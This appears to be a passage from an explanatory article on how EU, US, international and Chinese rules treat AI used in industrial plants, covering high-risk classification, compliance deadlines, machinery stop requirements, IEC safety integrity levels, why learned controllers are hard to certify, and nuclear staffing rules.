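An industrial AI system can become high-risk as a safety component in certain kinds of critical infrastructure. It can also become high-risk as a product that EU safety law already regulates, or as a safety component of such a product.

The infrastructure list covers critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives the example of an AI that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* calls the route "a narrow gateway". The list includes waterworks but not refineries, polymer plants, car factories or launch sites.

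AI in a chemical plant is more likely to be classed as high-risk because of the plant's equipment. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) list pressure equipment, gas-burning appliances and equipment for explosive atmospheres among the regulated products. The AI counts as high-risk only if the product also has to undergo a third-party conformity assessment, in which an outside body checks it against the rules. This applies whether the AI is built into the product or supplied later as an add-on or a remote service. However, it is unclear when a supervisory AI that runs a whole plant counts as a component of a single pressure vessel.

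Both routes depend on the definition of "safety component". An AI system qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, made this definition more explicit. An AI system used only for non-safety aspects of optimisation, automation or convenience is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

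The draft guidelines illustrate the exception with household gas appliances. An AI that makes combustion more efficient has no safety purpose, but it is a safety component if its failure could produce carbon monoxide or cause a fire or explosion. An AI that only schedules the heating is not a safety component, because its failure would at worst leave the house cold or raise the bill.

At the heated reactor, an AI that adjusts setpoints to save steam looks like the combustion optimiser. However, if the safety instrumented system would catch every dangerous setpoint, the owner can argue that a failure of the AI would only cause a trip. The draft partly supports this argument, because it requires the danger to be real in the product's context, not merely theoretical. A better safety system could therefore free the owner from the duty to provide human oversight of the AI. That is defensible,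 but a regulator should also ask how the owner knows the safety system would catch every dangerous setpoint.

An AI that handles abnormal situations is harder to keep outside the definition. The draft lists detecting abnormal behaviour that may lead to harm as a safety function, and it determines a system's purpose partly from its sales materials. Advertising an AI as preventing accidents may therefore make it a safety component, while similar software sold to save energy would count only if it met the second test.

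These guidelines carry less weight than the law. The European Commission published them for comment on 19 May 2026, and they quote the definition as it stood before the Omnibus. A final version could set a different boundary.

Like every company that uses AI, plants outside the high-risk class must take measures to support their staff's understanding of it. The Omnibus adds that they don't have to guarantee any particular level of understanding. Ordinary law on workplace safety and major accidents also still applies.

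### Nobody has to comply yet

The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules just before most of them were due to apply. Lawmakers delayed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

| Kind of high-risk AI | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, including critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products and their safety components | 2 August 2028 |

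As of late 2026, Article 14 doesn't yet apply to any plant, and it may never apply to some of the AI that plants install before it takes effect. A system in use before the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly. The exemption covers the type and model, so a vendor that sold one unit before that date can keep selling identical ones. Even exempt systems must comply by 2 August 2030 if they are intended for public authorities.

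A private water company that installs a supervisory AI in November 2027 could run the same design for 15 years without meeting Article 14. But vendors replace AI models much more often than that, and whether a new model is a "significant" change of design will probably be disputed. The rule gives owners some reason to keep an old model when a better one is available.

### Machines that change their own behaviour

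The Omnibus removed machinery from the direct scope of the AI Act's high-risk requirements, so Article 14 doesn't apply to the AI in factory robots and presses. Instead, the Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. On 20 January 2027, the regulation replaces an older directive, so for about 18 months manufacturers may have only the regulation's existing rules to follow.

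Those rules, as the European Union (2026) consolidated them in May, require a machine to have a control that brings it safely to a complete stop and takes priority over the start controls. A normal stop ends by cutting the energy to the moving parts. If production needs a stop that leaves the energy on, the control system has to monitor the machine and keep it stopped.

The emergency stop must work in every operating mode. It must stop the dangerous process as quickly as possible without creating new risks. Releasing the emergency stop may permit a restart but must not cause one. If several machines work together, it must also stop any connected equipment that would be dangerous to leave running. A manufacturer can omit the emergency stop if having one wouldn't reduce the risk. The regulation allows it only as a backup to other protection.

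Some requirements concern machines with "self-evolving behaviour", meaning that they change what they do as they learn:

- The machine must not act beyond its defined task and movement space.
- Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings in ways that could create a hazard, including while it is learning.
- People must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.
- Its safety software must record data about its safety decisions, and the data must remain available for a year.

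The manufacturer's risk assessment has to include hazards that could develop as the machine's behaviour evolves as intended. If a self-evolving component based on machine learning performs a safety function, an outside body has to assess it. A neural network trained and then frozen before delivery may not count as self-evolving, though it can be just as hard to check.

Under the regulation, manufacturers should also avoid monitoring tasks that need long concentration, a problem Bainbridge raised about control rooms. Where relevant, a self-evolving machine should communicate to its operators what it is going to do and why. These principles aim to reduce strain as far as possible, so they leave more room for argument than the rules on stops.

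EUROGIP, a French body that follows workplace safety in Europe, notes in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* that no harmonised machinery standards on AI are available yet. Manufacturers must still meet the legal requirements, and each has to work out for itself how to show that it does.

### A trip with a number attached

Process safety engineers set numerical targets for how reliably a trip, or automatic shutdown, must work. IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, is the general standard for electronic safety systems, and IEC 61511 applies its approach to process plants. Regulators commonly treat both standards as good practice, though they aren't laws.

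Both grade a safety function by its safety integrity level (SIL). For a function that acts only occasionally, such as a reactor trip, each level corresponds to a range for the average probability that it fails when needed. The last column below uses the rule from the previous section that if *n* trials produce no failures, the error rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence.

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Trials without failure to support the upper limit |
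|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 30 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 300 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 30,000 |

The stop button in the earlier example was out of order 5% of the time with yearly tests and about 0.4% with monthly ones. Based on those figures alone, monthly testing would raise its rating from SIL 1 to SIL 2. A real rating also depends on how the engineers designed the function and what backup equipment it has.

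To choose a level, an owner compares how often the trip will have to act with how often an accident would be tolerable:

$$\text{PFD}_{\text{required}} = \frac{\text{tolerable accidents per year}}{\text{demands per year}}$$

Suppose an owner would tolerate a ruptured reactor once in 5,000 years. If the supervisory AI's good record leads the owner to expect it to cause a dangerous overpressure only once in 100 years, the trip's probability of failure on demand (PFD) could be as high as 1 in 50, which is SIL 1.

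IEC 61511 doesn't allow that calculation. Unless the owner builds the normal control system to the safety standard, the owner can't assume that it causes dangerous demands less often than 10⁻⁵ times an hour, or about once in 11 years. The required probability is then

$$\frac{0.0002}{0.0876} \approx 0.0023$$

and the trip needs to be SIL 2. (A full analysis would add the demands from other causes, such as a failed pump.) However impressive the AI's record, the owner can't use it to justify a much weaker trip.

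The calculation also requires the trip to be independent of the control loop. If the two share a pressure sensor, a fault in that sensor could disable both, whatever the trip's rating. IEC 61511 therefore calls for the safety system to be separate enough from normal control that a control fault can't compromise it. An owner can still share a sensor or valve between the two systems, but has to show that the combination is safe enough. Under this principle, a supervisory AI can read data from the safety system but shouldn't be able to change anything in it.

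### Why a learned controller is hard to certify

Equipment can fail because a part wears out, and an engineer can estimate how often that happens. It can also fail because of a design error, which causes a failure every time the same conditions occur. The standards deal with design errors mainly by requiring engineers to write down what the function must do, derive the design from that, and check each step against the one before.

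That method suits a rule such as "close the feed valve above 3.8 bar". Training sets millions of numbers in a neural network, and no engineer can point to the ones that implement the pressure limit. If the training data contains no example of a blocked vent during a start-up, there may be no written requirement that reveals the omission. Retraining can also change how the network responds to cases it handled well before, so engineers have to start the checks again.

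Testing can't easily make up for this. The 3,000 trials that support a SIL 3 claim have to be independent and representative of the conditions the plant will face, but 3,000 simulated overpressures may all rely on the same mistaken assumption about the reactor.

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 recommends against using AI to correct faults in safety software from SIL 2 upwards. This is still allowed, but anyone who does it has to justify the choice to an assessor.

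Newer guidance is less dismissive of AI. Sharma and Pursiainen discuss two documents that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the IEC issued in 2024. The first, TR 5469, covers AI in functions that affect safety. It sorts AI technologies into three groups: those for which existing safety standards are enough, those for which extra measures could fill the gaps, and those for which no adequate method is known. It also covers putting conventional safety functions around AI-run equipment. TR 5469 is a technical report, so it gives engineers information but no requirements that a product could be certified against. ISO and the IEC have been working on a more detailed follow-up, TS 22440.

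The second document, TS 8200, covers controllability, including whether people can observe the system, how control passes from the AI to a person, how the AI reacts to uncertainty, and how to verify all this. It is more relevant than TR 5469 to the difficulties of taking over a plant, though it applies to AI systems in general.

For now, the practical solution is to leave the AI out of the safety calculation. The AI at Yokkaichi moves two valves while the plant's interlocks stay active, so the trip, rather than the AI, has to be proven safe to SIL 2, and the trip is simple enough to test.

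### Reactors that need no help from operators

Nuclear regulation has traditionally relied on a licensed crew in the control room. The usual US rules require at least two senior operators and two operators per shift for a single operating reactor. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Part 53, a new framework for licensing advanced reactors, instead lets a company propose its own staffing and justify it with an analysis of what people will have to do.

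In the version that the commission proposed in October 2024, each operator needs an individual licence from the commission if people have to act to limit the consequences of an accident. If the plant can protect the public without any human action, its operators can work under a general licence, and the company trains and qualifies them under an approved programme. The final wording may differ in its details.

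The company's safety analysis has to show that physical properties or engineered features will keep the radiation dose within limits, and that a plausible human error can't disable those features. A promise that operators will rarely be needed isn't enough. A reactor that cools itself by natural circulation might meet this requirement, but one that depends on an AI to start a pump would face all the difficulties of certifying a learned controller.

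Under the proposal, a person is responsible for operation at all times and can monitor the reactor and shut it down, even if the plant needs no human help. An autonomous flight safety system likewise protects a launch without needing a person, but the reactor differs in that its operator can order a shutdown at any time.

### Guidance without legal force

The US and its partners have so far relied on voluntary guidance for AI in industrial control systems. CISA's 2025 guidance advises owners to understand the risks of AI, consider whether a particular use is justified, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and safe ways to fail. It also recommends keeping people in the loop for important decisions. An owner who ignores the guidance breaks no law, but would find that decision hard to explain after an accident.

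China doesn't appear to have a general rule about who must supervise an AI in a plant. Its 2023 measures on generative AI cover services offered to the public, not models that companies use only internally, so they wouldn't normally apply to a language model advising a refinery's operators. But China has adopted the two IEC safety standards as recommended national standards, GB/T 20438 and GB/T 21109. A Chinese plant that follows them has to meet the same requirement for an independent trip as a European one.

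### Approve, stop, or stay safe without either

| Regime | Must a person approve actions? | Must a person be able to stop it? | Must it be safe if nobody acts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | No, for industrial AI | Yes, the AI system | Not directly |
| Machinery Regulation | Not in automatic mode, if starting is safe | Yes, with few exceptions | Largely, through built-in protection |
| IEC 61508 and 61511 | No | Not the main requirement | Yes, to a stated probability |
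| Part 53, as proposed, for a plant that needs no human action | No | Yes | Yes |
| CISA's guidance | Advised for important decisions | Advised | Advised |

None of the binding rules in the table makes routine human approval the main protection. That is probably wise, because a person checking 40 proposals an hour would miss many errors. The AI Act relies most on a person who can step in, while the process safety standards rely least on one because an operator may be busy, mistaken or too late.

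Automatic trips and human override work best together. Operators can judge whether an odd smell near a pump is worth a shutdown, which a trip can't do, but they can't reliably respond in time to a pressure rise that takes ten seconds. An AI-directed chemical plant in the EU could be legally required to have the trip but not to let operators override the AI, because its AI isn't a safety component.

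None of these regimes requires the crew to show that it can run the plant for a stated time without the AI. An owner who wants a crew that can do this for 72 hours has to write the requirement into the plant's procedures and the vendor's contract.
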